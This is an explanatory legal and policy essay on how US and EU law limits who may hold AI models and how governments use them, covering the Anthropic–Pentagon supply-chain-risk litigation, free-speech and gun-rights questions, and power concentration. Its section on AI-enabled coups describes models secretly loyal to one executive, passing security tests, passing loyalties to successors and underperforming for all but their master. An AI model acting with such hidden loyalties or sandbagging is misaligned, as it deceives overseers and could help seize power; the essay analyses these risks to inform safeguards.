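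The right to appeal an export control is weak partly because Congress chose to limit it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export control decisions from most of the usual rules that let courts review what agencies do. A court can still hear a claim that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers, but it would struggle to review whether the evidence about Fable 5 justified the order.

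The lack of rules matters less when a developer decides than when the government does, at least while several developers compete. A defender that Anthropic rejects can apply to OpenAI. If officials influence both companies' lists, a rejected organisation may have nowhere else to apply, and it may never learn that the government was involved.

Speed is the best argument for leaving officials so much discretion. A new model can reach millions of people on the day of its release, and writing a regulation with public comment takes months. The June order took both models offline within hours.

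Congress could allow emergency orders but limit them. A statute could let an agency suspend a model for, say, 14 days if the agency gives the developer its evidence, and require a judge's approval to extend the suspension. Classified evidence need not prevent this, because the court that approves foreign intelligence wiretaps has handled secret evidence since the late 1970s. Under such a law, Commerce would have had to defend its case against Fable 5 before a judge by 26 June, the day it instead sent Anthropic a list of approved users.

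## Can law limit how a government itself uses AI for force and surveillance?

The US government helps choose the customers for some AI models and also uses those models itself. Its intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the White House wants them to have more such models, so a rule barring these agencies from possessing them is unlikely. Most existing limits restrict how the agencies use the models, and the executive branch wrote many of those limits itself.

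### Rules the executive can rewrite

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive permits such weapons if their design lets people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most new designs before development and again before the weapon enters service. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need, and some defensive systems, such as those that protect ships from missiles, are exempt.

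The law of war still applies, so deliberately attacking civilians is a crime whatever the weapon. But Forethought points out that the directive is the only rule specifically about autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon could rescind it at any time. Congress has so far asked mainly for information. A 2023 law requires the defense secretary to notify Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, so Congress would learn about a change only after it had happened. A 2024 law requires regular reports on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys.

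The directive also barely covers general-purpose models, which Forethought says are not specifically regulated in the military. A model that recommends targets to an officer probably falls outside the reviews because the officer makes the final choice, even if the model recommends 200 targets in an hour, which leaves the officer 18 seconds for each.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The systems must be reliable and controllable, and must comply with applicable laws, policies and guidance. The executive branch writes the policies and guidance itself, so only the laws bind it from outside.

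### Data the government can buy

American surveillance law has a gap that matters more as AI improves. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company. Many phone apps also collect location data, which brokers buy and resell. Federal agencies have bought this data without warrants, arguing that *Carpenter* covers records the government forces a company to hand over, not records on open sale. A 1986 law forbids phone and email companies to volunteer customer records to the government, but it does not cover most brokers. In April 2024, the House passed a bill to close the gap, but it died in the Senate.

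Suppose an agency buys location records for a million phones. The records usually carry an advertising number instead of a name, but an analyst can often identify the owner from where the phone is at night and during working hours. At ten minutes per phone, one analyst would need about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work. An agency with enough AI agents could finish in days, then find which of those people had attended a particular protest.

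Some existing limits on surveillance would still apply when a government uses AI. Executive Order 12333 and the procedures under it restrict how intelligence agencies collect and keep information about Americans, but a president can change the order. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts the records federal agencies may keep on how people exercise their First Amendment rights, with an exception for authorised law-enforcement activity.

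### Europe's limits on live face recognition

The European Union has put more of its limits into legislation. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places, with some exceptions. These systems typically use cameras to compare people's faces with a database as they walk past.

The exceptions cover searches for missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping, imminent threats to life, terrorist threats, and suspects in listed serious crimes. A country must pass its own law before its police can use them. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start first but must ask for approval within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop and delete the results.

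This gives somebody outside the police the power to refuse, as the US foreign intelligence court does for wiretaps. But the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whichever body uses them. A police force that wants to identify everyone at a demonstration would have to fit one of the exceptions, while a domestic intelligence service could run the same software on the same cameras for national security without being covered by the Act. National law and human rights law would still apply, but the EU's most specific rule does not cover the agencies whose surveillance is most secretive.

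### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

In the United States, the AI supplier Anthropic tried to fill some of these gaps by contract. Its terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin found that the limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts or enforce the limits technically, so it relied on the department to honor them. At first, the department did not treat the limits as a security problem. It granted Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

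That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the department move to another supplier. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

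On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to justify together, because calling the company a supply chain risk implies that Claude is too dangerous for the military to use, while invoking the Act implies that it is too important to do without.

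Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, that ban would stop military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

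Many agencies obeyed within days, including the Treasury, which has little to do with weapons. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the announcements, and the company estimated that the full measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

Hegseth made the formal designations on 3 March under two laws. Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. That same day, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official leading the negotiations, emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

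### Judge Lin's ruling

Anthropic had to sue twice because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. It challenged the first designation, made under section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, before Judge Lin in San Francisco. The second was made under section 4713 of title 41, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that this law lets an excluded company petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days.

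Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin read this as referring to covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a product, and held that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that Hegseth had skipped a required step. The law lets him exclude a supplier only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and he must explain to Congress which ones he considered. His letters to Congress contained no such explanation.

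The government's evidence was a four-page memo by Michael. The main concern was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that a model does not change once the department has installed it, that the company cannot access it, and that the department tests any replacement first. The government then largely abandoned its argument and said that it could no longer trust Anthropic. One reason it gave was that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to that use.

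Lin also found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public statements, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond before they acted. Michael's memo supports the First Amendment finding, because he wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government answered that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private. Hegseth's threat of 24 February partly supports that answer, since it depended on whether Anthropic accepted the contract terms, not on whether the company kept quiet. But officials had negotiated over those terms for months and did not mention a supply chain risk until the press reported the dispute. The government had to prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech, and it offered little evidence of that.

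The order requiring military contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic was the easiest part of the case because the government conceded that no statute authorised it.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the second designation while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that the court weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military gets AI during an active conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth. But Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the Pentagon's action "spectacular overreach"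 (Whitford, 2026).

On 25 September the court rejected Anthropic's challenge by two votes to one. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing national security tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

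The wording of the two laws explains much of the difference between the rulings. Section 3252 requires an "adversary", while section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. The majority did not think section 4713 required a bad motive, so it could say it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions and still rule for the Pentagon.

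The judges also focused on different technical risks. Much of Lin's ruling concerned whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery. The D.C. Circuit emphasised the restrictions that Anthropic admits it builds into Claude beforehand. A model trained to refuse certain tasks will refuse them even when it has no connection to its developer. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

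The government had one mild example of such a failure. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used an ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The Pentagon's tests should catch most such refusals, as Lin thought, but they might miss one that appears only in rare battlefield conditions. These refusals are a reason to test a model thoroughly or buy another one. They are weaker evidence that Anthropic would secretly change Claude, and the two limits in dispute were in the contract.

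The courts also disagreed about retaliation. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, but Reuters reports that the D.C. Circuit rejected the same claim about the second designation. Henderson dissented, probably arguing that Anthropic did not fall within the 2018 law's definition of a risk. The Clearinghouse's summary says she argued that it did, but this is probably an error, because that view would have supported the majority.

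### What the rulings leave open

The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their defence work, but it does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Lin's ruling struck down the other designation, along with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, so a contractor such as the boot company may use Claude for its emails. She did not require the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic, and according to MeriTalk, the Pentagon may still choose another supplier by lawful means.

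Neither court had to decide whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing, and neither ruled on whether the Defense Production Act could force a developer to supply a model without its usual limits. Hegseth threatened to use the Act this way but never did, and Lin treated the threat only as evidence that he did not really see Anthropic as a saboteur.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could matter most for limits that developers train into their models. If the definition depends only on what a supplier does, officials might apply it to any model that refuses tasks they consider lawful. They could also try to apply it to AI designed to refuse illegal orders, by arguing that the model might misjudge what is illegal. The ruling does not go that far, and another court could confine it to the facts of this dispute.

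On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. The government had appealed Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### Should suppliers set limits where statutes are silent?

The government's best argument is that it is accountable to voters, who can remove a president but not the chief executive of an AI company. Even Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. A supplier's limits may also reflect values that most citizens reject. In 2022 Elon Musk refused an emergency request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to attack Russian ships. People who admire Anthropic's limits may be less comfortable with Musk's decision, although in both cases a private company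 decided how an army could use its product.

A limit with exceptions could be especially awkward in a war. Michael said in a sworn statement that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If that is accurate, an officer facing an attack might have needed the company's permission. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in military decisions beyond its usage policy, but approving exceptions by phone would have given it one in practice.

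The accountability argument is weaker when Congress, which voters also elect, has not acted. No statute specifies how far the Pentagon may go in using AI to analyse purchased data about Americans, so a contract allowing "all lawful uses" leaves the decision to executive officials, who interpret the law themselves, often in secret. They can also rewrite Directive 3000.09. A contractual limit at least requires them to negotiate with another party that can refuse.

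Anthropic's two limits also deserve different treatment. The limit on autonomous warfare rested partly on a claim about reliability, and a developer usually knows more than its customers about how its model fails. A developer can refuse to support a use it considers unreliable without claiming a veto over military policy, just as a manufacturer can refuse to certify a crane for 20 tonnes without claiming one over construction policy. The surveillance limit depended more on a political judgement about how much the government should know about its citizens, and Anthropic has no special authority on that.

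In practice, suppliers' limits give little protection. Anthropic could not see whether the Pentagon obeyed them. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon around the time Anthropic's talks collapsed. One company's refusal can delay a use of AI, but it can't prevent it if a competitor sells a similar model.

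A supplier should still be able to refuse to sell without being punished, because its refusal can show the public a gap in the law. Forethought thinks the Anthropic dispute has put autonomous weapons and surveillance on Congress's agenda, and that may turn out to be its most useful effect. Congress passes defence and intelligence bills every year, and members can attach provisions to them more easily than they can pass a separate law. Such a provision could, for example, require agencies to get a warrant before using AI to search purchased location data about Americans. It could also write the directive's reviews of autonomous weapons into law, so the Pentagon could not drop them on its own.

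Forethought concedes that rules like these may slow the government's adoption of AI, which would be a serious drawback if rival states did not follow them. Congress would also need a way to check whether agencies obeyed. Forethought suggests requiring agencies to keep full logs of their AI use and giving GAO, Congress's auditor, more capacity to examine AI in national security work. The logs would record a forbidden search even if the supplier could not see it and nobody in the agency reported it.

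## Which constitutional rights restrict such laws?

Laws that limit how government agencies use AI seldom raise questions about individual rights, because an agency has no right to free speech or to bear arms. In the United States, private people have both rights, under the First and Second Amendments, and companies can claim free speech too. American limits on who may hold an AI model must therefore respect the First Amendment and perhaps the Second. An agency that applies such limits also needs authority from Congress and must follow fair procedures.

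### Is computer code speech?

The first important cases concerned export rules on encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, needed a licence to publish the source code (the text that programmers write and read) of his encryption program, Snuffle. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for Bernstein because cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas to each other. But the court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion. The rehearing never took place, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent.

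In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor challenged export rules that restricted him from posting encryption code on his website. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, which it compared to a musical score that only musicians can read. It sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether the rules passed intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and to restrict little more speech than necessary. The Second Circuit used the same test in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) to uphold a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program made a computer do.

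More recent litigation concerns files for printing guns. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for weapons such as the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute these files to anyone in the state who lacks a manufacturer's licence, which in effect limits who may receive the information.

The Third Circuit ruled against the company in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026), holding that the First Amendment covers code only when people use it to express or communicate ideas. Judges must consider the type of code, who is communicating with whom, and what the code is for. Judge Cheryl Krause rejected a comparison between code and musical scores, because playing a score is always expressive and running a program may not be. She added that laws against distributing computer viruses or ransomware do not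 automatically violate free speech.

Defense Distributed lost mainly because its complaint did not explain what its files did or what ideas they conveyed, and it turned down a chance to add this. The Third Circuit therefore did not settle whether gun files are speech. In April, it refused to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In its August petition to the Supreme Court, Defense Distributed (2026) argues that the appeals courts now disagree about when the First Amendment covers code.

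Another part of the decision may help lawmakers define dangerous models. The company argued that New Jersey's law was too vague because it covers files that "may be used" to program a printer to make a gun. The court answered that whether a file can do this is a question of fact that a jury can decide. A jury would find the same question harder for an AI model, whose ability to break into a bank's computers depends on its tools, its safeguards and the number of copies running.

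### Publishing, hosting and running a model

The right to publish model weights is the most disputed. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which are instructions to a machine. An article in Lawfare reaches the same conclusion about weights. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that helped bring the encryption cases, argues that export controls on language models threaten free expression because people need these tools to express themselves.

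The case against protecting weights is plausible, but *Bernstein* supports it less than Mark and Scher suggest. They read the Ninth Circuit as refusing to protect object code, which computers run. As Krause notes, the court expressed no opinion on object code because it had no evidence about how people use it to communicate. The *Corley* court even assumed that the First Amendment can cover object code when programmers share it with each other. Under the Third Circuit's approach, a university that publishes weights so that other researchers can check its experiments might have a good claim, while a company that sends the same weights to a customer who only wants to run them would have a weaker one.

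Customers of a hosted model receive text but not the weights, and the Supreme Court has long recognised a right to receive speech. In 1965 it struck down a law that required Americans to request foreign communist propaganda in writing before the post office would deliver it. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people produce with a model as the users' own speech, without treating the model as a speaker. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) criticises an early ruling in which a judge doubted that "words strung together by an LLM are speech".

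Salib, a law professor, thinks AI outputs are not protected speech, partly because safety laws have to restrict what models output and would face the strictest constitutional tests if courts treated every output as speech. Courts can avoid much of this problem by looking at what a law blocks. A law that stops a hosted model from giving unverified customers working exploits mostly restricts functional code, whereas the June order against Anthropic stopped foreigners from using Fable 5 for anything, including essays and translations. Foreigners abroad generally cannot claim First Amendment rights, but those living in the United States usually can, so the order was most open to challenge where it applied inside the country.

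Running a model to attack a computer has the weakest claim to First Amendment protection. *Corley* held that the Amendment never protects a programmer's commands to a computer, and writing the commands in English should make no difference. But someone who runs a model at home to write political pamphlets is using it much like a printing press. A ban on all private use would restrict a great deal of speech, whereas a limit on running hundreds of hacking agents would restrict very little.

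### Stopping publication in advance

Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are government orders that prevent speech instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart, one of six in the majority, would have required proof that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

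Mark and Scher think a law that made AI research secret would have to pass this strict test. They are more optimistic about a licensing system for releasing models, which they call an administrative prior restraint. The main precedent for such systems is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The Supreme Court held that a censor must quickly either issue the licence or go to court and prove that the film is unprotected, and that the court must then rule promptly.

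A mandatory version of the White House's 30-day review could be designed to meet the requirements of *Freedman*. The June letter to Anthropic did not meet them, because it took effect immediately, had no end date and left the company to start any court case. But a developer could rely on *Freedman* only if a judge first agreed that releasing the model was speech.

### Could a robot or a program be an "arm"?

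In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the Second Amendment gives individuals a right to keep a handgun at home for self-defence. The right covers weapons in "common use" for lawful purposes. Governments may still ban "dangerous and unusual" weapons, and the Court indicated that these include machine guns. Gun-rights lawyers argue that a weapon must be both dangerous and unusual to be banned, so a state cannot ban a dangerous weapon that many people own (Reason, *Second Amendment Roundup*, 2025).

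*New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022) made gun laws harder to defend. If the Second Amendment's text covers what a person wants to do, the government must show that its restriction fits the country's historical tradition of regulating firearms, and evidence that the law saves lives is not enough. The test also applies to rules on how people acquire guns. In September 2026 the Fifth Circuit used it to strike down the federal ban on buying handguns directly across state lines (Smith, 2026, *Elite Precision Customs v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms, and Explosives*).

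The machine-gun ban has survived since *Bruen*, though support for it in the Fifth Circuit is narrowing. A panel of that court upheld the ban in January 2026, in a case about a handgun with a conversion device, according to AmmoLand's *Fifth Circuit Upholds Post-1986 Machine Gun Ban*. In April the full court voted 10–7 not to rehear the case. Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Signals Interest in Challenge to Machine-Gun Ban* (2026) reports that two of the ten said they might consider a future challenge. Together with the seven who voted to rehear, nine of the court's seventeen judges are therefore open to one.

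The plaintiffs in the Fifth Circuit's *Temple Gun Club v. Blanche* (2026) bring a different challenge, arguing that Congress's power over interstate commerce does not let it ban the mere possession of a machine gun. On 4 November the judges voted 9–8 against sending the case straight to the full court. The plaintiffs' argument would probably be weaker against a federal law on AI models, since developers sell access to them across the country.

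The Supreme Court may soon change the test. On 2 December it heard challenges to bans on AR-15-style rifles in Connecticut and Cook County, Illinois, and it will probably rule in the spring, according to NPR Illinois' *US Supreme Court to weigh bans on AR-15s, similar guns* (2026). Bloomberg's *AR-15 Bans in Doubt After Supreme Court Questions Gun Laws* reports that Chief Justice John Roberts asked whether a ban passed in 1990, before these rifles were in common use, would be constitutional today. The challengers' lawyer said it would not, arguing that citizens presumptively have a right to firearms of all kinds.

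Roberts's question matters for any new weapon. If popularity alone decides what the Constitution protects, a state can ban armed robots while few people own them but may lose that power once they sell well. Justice Elena Kagan suggested a different test, saying the machine-gun ban was about "a particular kind of dangerousness", according to KJLH's *Supreme Court’s conservative majority appears likely to strike bans*. Under that test, what a robot can do would matter more than how many are sold. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, whose vote may decide the case, suggested that governments could heavily regulate the rifles without banning them, which would favour licences over prohibitions.

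An armed robot would first have to count as an "arm". *Heller* quoted an eighteenth-century definition that included anything a person uses in anger to strike another, which could describe a remote-controlled gun. But the Court also referred to "bearable" arms and explained that to bear means to carry. Some scholars conclude that the right covers only weapons a person can carry by hand. Dan Terzian's *The Right to Bear (Robotic) Arms* (2013) argues that *Heller* created no such requirement and that robots could become protected arms. Even if he is right about a single robot, a hundred robots owned by one person look more like a private army, which *Presser* lets states forbid.

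Software has a weaker claim, because a program that steals data does not strike anyone. The US government once listed encryption as a munition, but that export policy does not settle what "arms" means in the Constitution. The New Jersey case could have tested whether the right covers gun files, but the Third Circuit dismissed the Second Amendment claim because nobody had alleged that the law stopped them from printing a gun. Software that aims a weapon is a closer case, because it is part of something that is clearly an arm. Appeals courts already disagree about whether silencers are protected, according to Gun Talk's *The best year for the Second Amendment since Heller*.

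### What agencies must show

A court can block an agency's action, even one that respects free speech, if Congress never authorized it. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political significance. Since 2024, judges have also had to interpret ambiguous laws themselves instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading. Mark and Scher conclude that a licensing system for AI models would need a new Act of Congress. They also worry that normal rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains its final decision, is too slow for AI.

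The Cato Institute objects that the executive can now restrict a model without a specific statute. It reports that Emil Michael, now vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Task Force, has said the government would probably use export controls again against a company that does not "cooperate". But Cato goes too far in claiming that companies cannot turn to the courts. Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's blacklisting, and Judge Lin ruled that officials had retaliated against it and given it no chance to respond.

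Companies can demand a fair procedure even in security cases. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, to sell wind farms near a US Navy site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit held in 2014 that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it reply, though the court did not question the president's judgement about the risk. Because this protection depends on having something to lose, a developer that already sells a model has a better claim than one still waiting for permission. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to specify when a developer's entitlement begins.

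Judges defer most on the security risk itself. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that banned the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed that the law affected speech but gave substantial weight to the government's fears about Chinese access to Americans' data, which Congress had debated before passing the law. By contrast, Congress had passed no law authorising the government to block publication of the Pentagon Papers, and several justices in that case thought this important.

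### Proportionality in Europe

European courts usually ask whether a restriction is proportionate. It must pursue a legitimate aim, help to achieve it, go no further than necessary and strike a fair balance with the rights it limits. The test does not depend on whether similar laws existed in the eighteenth century. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice used it to uphold tighter rules on semi-automatic firearms against a challenge from the Czech Republic.

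A court can still strike down a security measure as disproportionate. In 2009 the British Treasury barred the country's financial firms from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, over its alleged links to Iran's nuclear programme. The UK Supreme Court quashed the order in 2013, partly because the Treasury had not justified singling out one bank when others posed a similar risk. Anthropic could have made the same argument about Fable 5, since it found in tests that GPT-5.5 could identify the same software flaws.

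### Which rules are most likely to survive?

Limits on the government's own agencies look safest because they avoid claims about speech and arms, although a president might object that some interfere with his command of the armed forces. The safest limit on private holders is probably a licensing statute for a narrow capability, such as hosted hacking agents without safeguards, that gives applicants a quick decision and access to a judge. Requiring a licence for armed robots also looks fairly safe while few people own them, though the AR-15 ruling could change that.

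An agency order that blocks all use of one company's general-purpose model, without clear authority from Congress, would be the most vulnerable to challenge in court. A ban on publishing AI research would also be hard to defend, even if Congress passed it. A ban on publishing weights falls between these two. It would be easier to defend if it covered only models that scored above a threshold on a test of dangerous capabilities and still let researchers apply for access.

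No American court appears to have decided whether publishing a model's weights is speech, whether customers have a First Amendment right to keep using a hosted model, or whether the Second Amendment covers an armed robot or a hacking program. More than 25 years after *Bernstein*, the Supreme Court has still not decided when computer code counts as speech.

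## Does limiting the holders concentrate power, and can rules prevent it?

A licensing law for hacking agents could survive every constitutional challenge and still be dangerous, because it would leave the capability with the few who qualify, and they might use it against everyone else. This objection is weaker for machine guns, because a few people with much better AI than anyone else might be able to take over a country, and a collector with 20 machine guns could not.

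### How AI could make a coup easier

Even a dictator needs soldiers who obey, officials who carry out decisions and workers who keep the economy going. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove the need for these people once it surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as planning, hacking and weapons design. It identifies three things that would make a coup easier.

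One is an AI workforce that openly obeys a single leader. For example, an army might replace some soldiers with robots during a tense period. If the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief, the designers might train them to follow both the law and his orders without settling which comes first. If he later orders the robots to surround the parliament, some may obey, even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought them. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said that current US law might allow military robots that simply follow the commander-in-chief's instructions.

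AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. A chief executive whose AI engineers obey only him could tell them to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model would help build its successor and pass the loyalty on. Eventually an army might buy robots that pass every security test but answer to the executive. Researchers have trained models to hide a goal until they can act on it. These demonstrations were crude, and in 2025 Forethought judged that it would be very hard to give a prominent model a hidden loyalty without colleagues noticing. It expects secrecy to become easier as AI takes over the research and fewer people look at the code.

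Finally, a few people, such as senior executives or officials, could keep the most powerful systems for themselves. Someone with far better hacking tools than anyone else could take control of an army's existing robots. A possession rule affects this danger more directly than the others because it determines who has access.

Each of these risks makes the others more likely. If only one company has the best research models, outside auditors may lack the tools to find loyalties it has hidden in its own models. A secretly loyal model could also do poor work for everyone except its master, who would then have exclusive access to its real abilities even if the whole country used it.

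Davidson thinks a plotter could succeed if 10 percent of an army's AI systems were secretly loyal to him and the other 90 percent did nothing during the confusion of the coup. He draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers facing a coup mostly want to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and announce that they have already won.

Nobody has carried out a coup like this, and no country has an army of robots. The leading AI developers have recently been only weeks or months apart, so none has the overwhelming advantage that the worst scenarios require. Forethought expects the gap to widen if AI starts to automate AI research, or if a government merges the leading developers into one project. The argument is therefore a good reason to be careful about who holds future systems, but it does not show that today's restrictions have brought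 any country close to a coup.

### When restriction is still justified

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments let a technology spread if it helps defenders more than attackers, and limit it if it helps attackers more and could cause a catastrophe. The paper treats the choice as debatable when attackers have the advantage but can do only local harm.

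They think attackers have the advantage with both engineered pathogens and attacks on critical infrastructure. A pathogen spreads by itself, while a vaccine takes time to develop. Power and water companies may leave software flaws unfixed for years because they cannot interrupt the service, the software's maker has gone out of business, or other equipment depends on the old version. A web browser such as Chrome is easier to defend because it gets frequent updates. The test can therefore give different results for the same AI model, depending on what the user attacks.

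The test shows when to restrict a technology, but not how few people should have it. The forum post *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* takes an extreme position. It argues that if AI makes even one cheap weapon that nobody can defend against, a central authority must control the technology before others get it. It suggests that ordinary people might still live well, because AI would create so much wealth that a few generous rulers could support everyone.

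A commenter replies that many people enjoy power over others more than generosity. On this view, ordinary people gained political rights because they could threaten the powerful, as when a peasant with a gun could kill a knight, and they will lose those rights if they lose that ability. Relying on rulers' generosity is risky, as the commenter says, but giving everyone catastrophic weapons would be a poor substitute for political rights, since a pathogen released in protest would kill the protester's neighbours as well as the ruler. Strikes and mass refusal put pressure on rulers with much less danger to everyone else, although they would be less effective if AI could replace the strikers.

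The law could allow a few independent holders, a middle option between one holder and everybody. Compared with having one holder, this somewhat raises the risk of misuse but makes it much less likely that one holder dominates everyone else. Suppose each holder independently has a 1 percent chance of misusing or leaking a capability. The chance that at least one does so is 1 percent with one holder, about 10 percent with ten (1 − 0.99^10), and almost 100 percent with a thousand. But the chance that all ten join the same plot is negligible.

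Dividing these capabilities among several holders can prevent power from concentrating only if the holders are independent. Ten agencies whose heads all owe their jobs to one president are more like one holder than ten.

### The advantage for large companies

Rules on who may hold AI can also protect large companies from competition. If a licence costs $10 million in tests, lawyers and security, a company with $50 billion in revenue can easily afford it, but a start-up may be unable to pay.

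Secret rules make this worse. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models. Officials had previewed it with selected technology companies but largely left out smaller and open-source developers. If the framework covers only closed models, as leaks suggest, open-source developers may have lost little so far. But a small company with a closed model cannot prepare for a review whose rules only its larger competitors have seen.

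This is a security problem as well as a commercial one, because every competitor that gives up leaves one fewer independent company to check the others. A government could publish its criteria and pay for small developers' tests. But it should not relax its security requirements for them, because a thief will steal a model from whichever company protects it worst.

### Sharing access

Forethought recommends sharing access according to what the capability does. Tools for political strategy and general office work should usually go to the public. If they are too dangerous to release publicly, employees, auditors, foreign governments and representatives of all political parties should still have them. Hacking tools should go first to the people who secure critical systems. Military research tools should stay restricted, with several government bodies supervising them.

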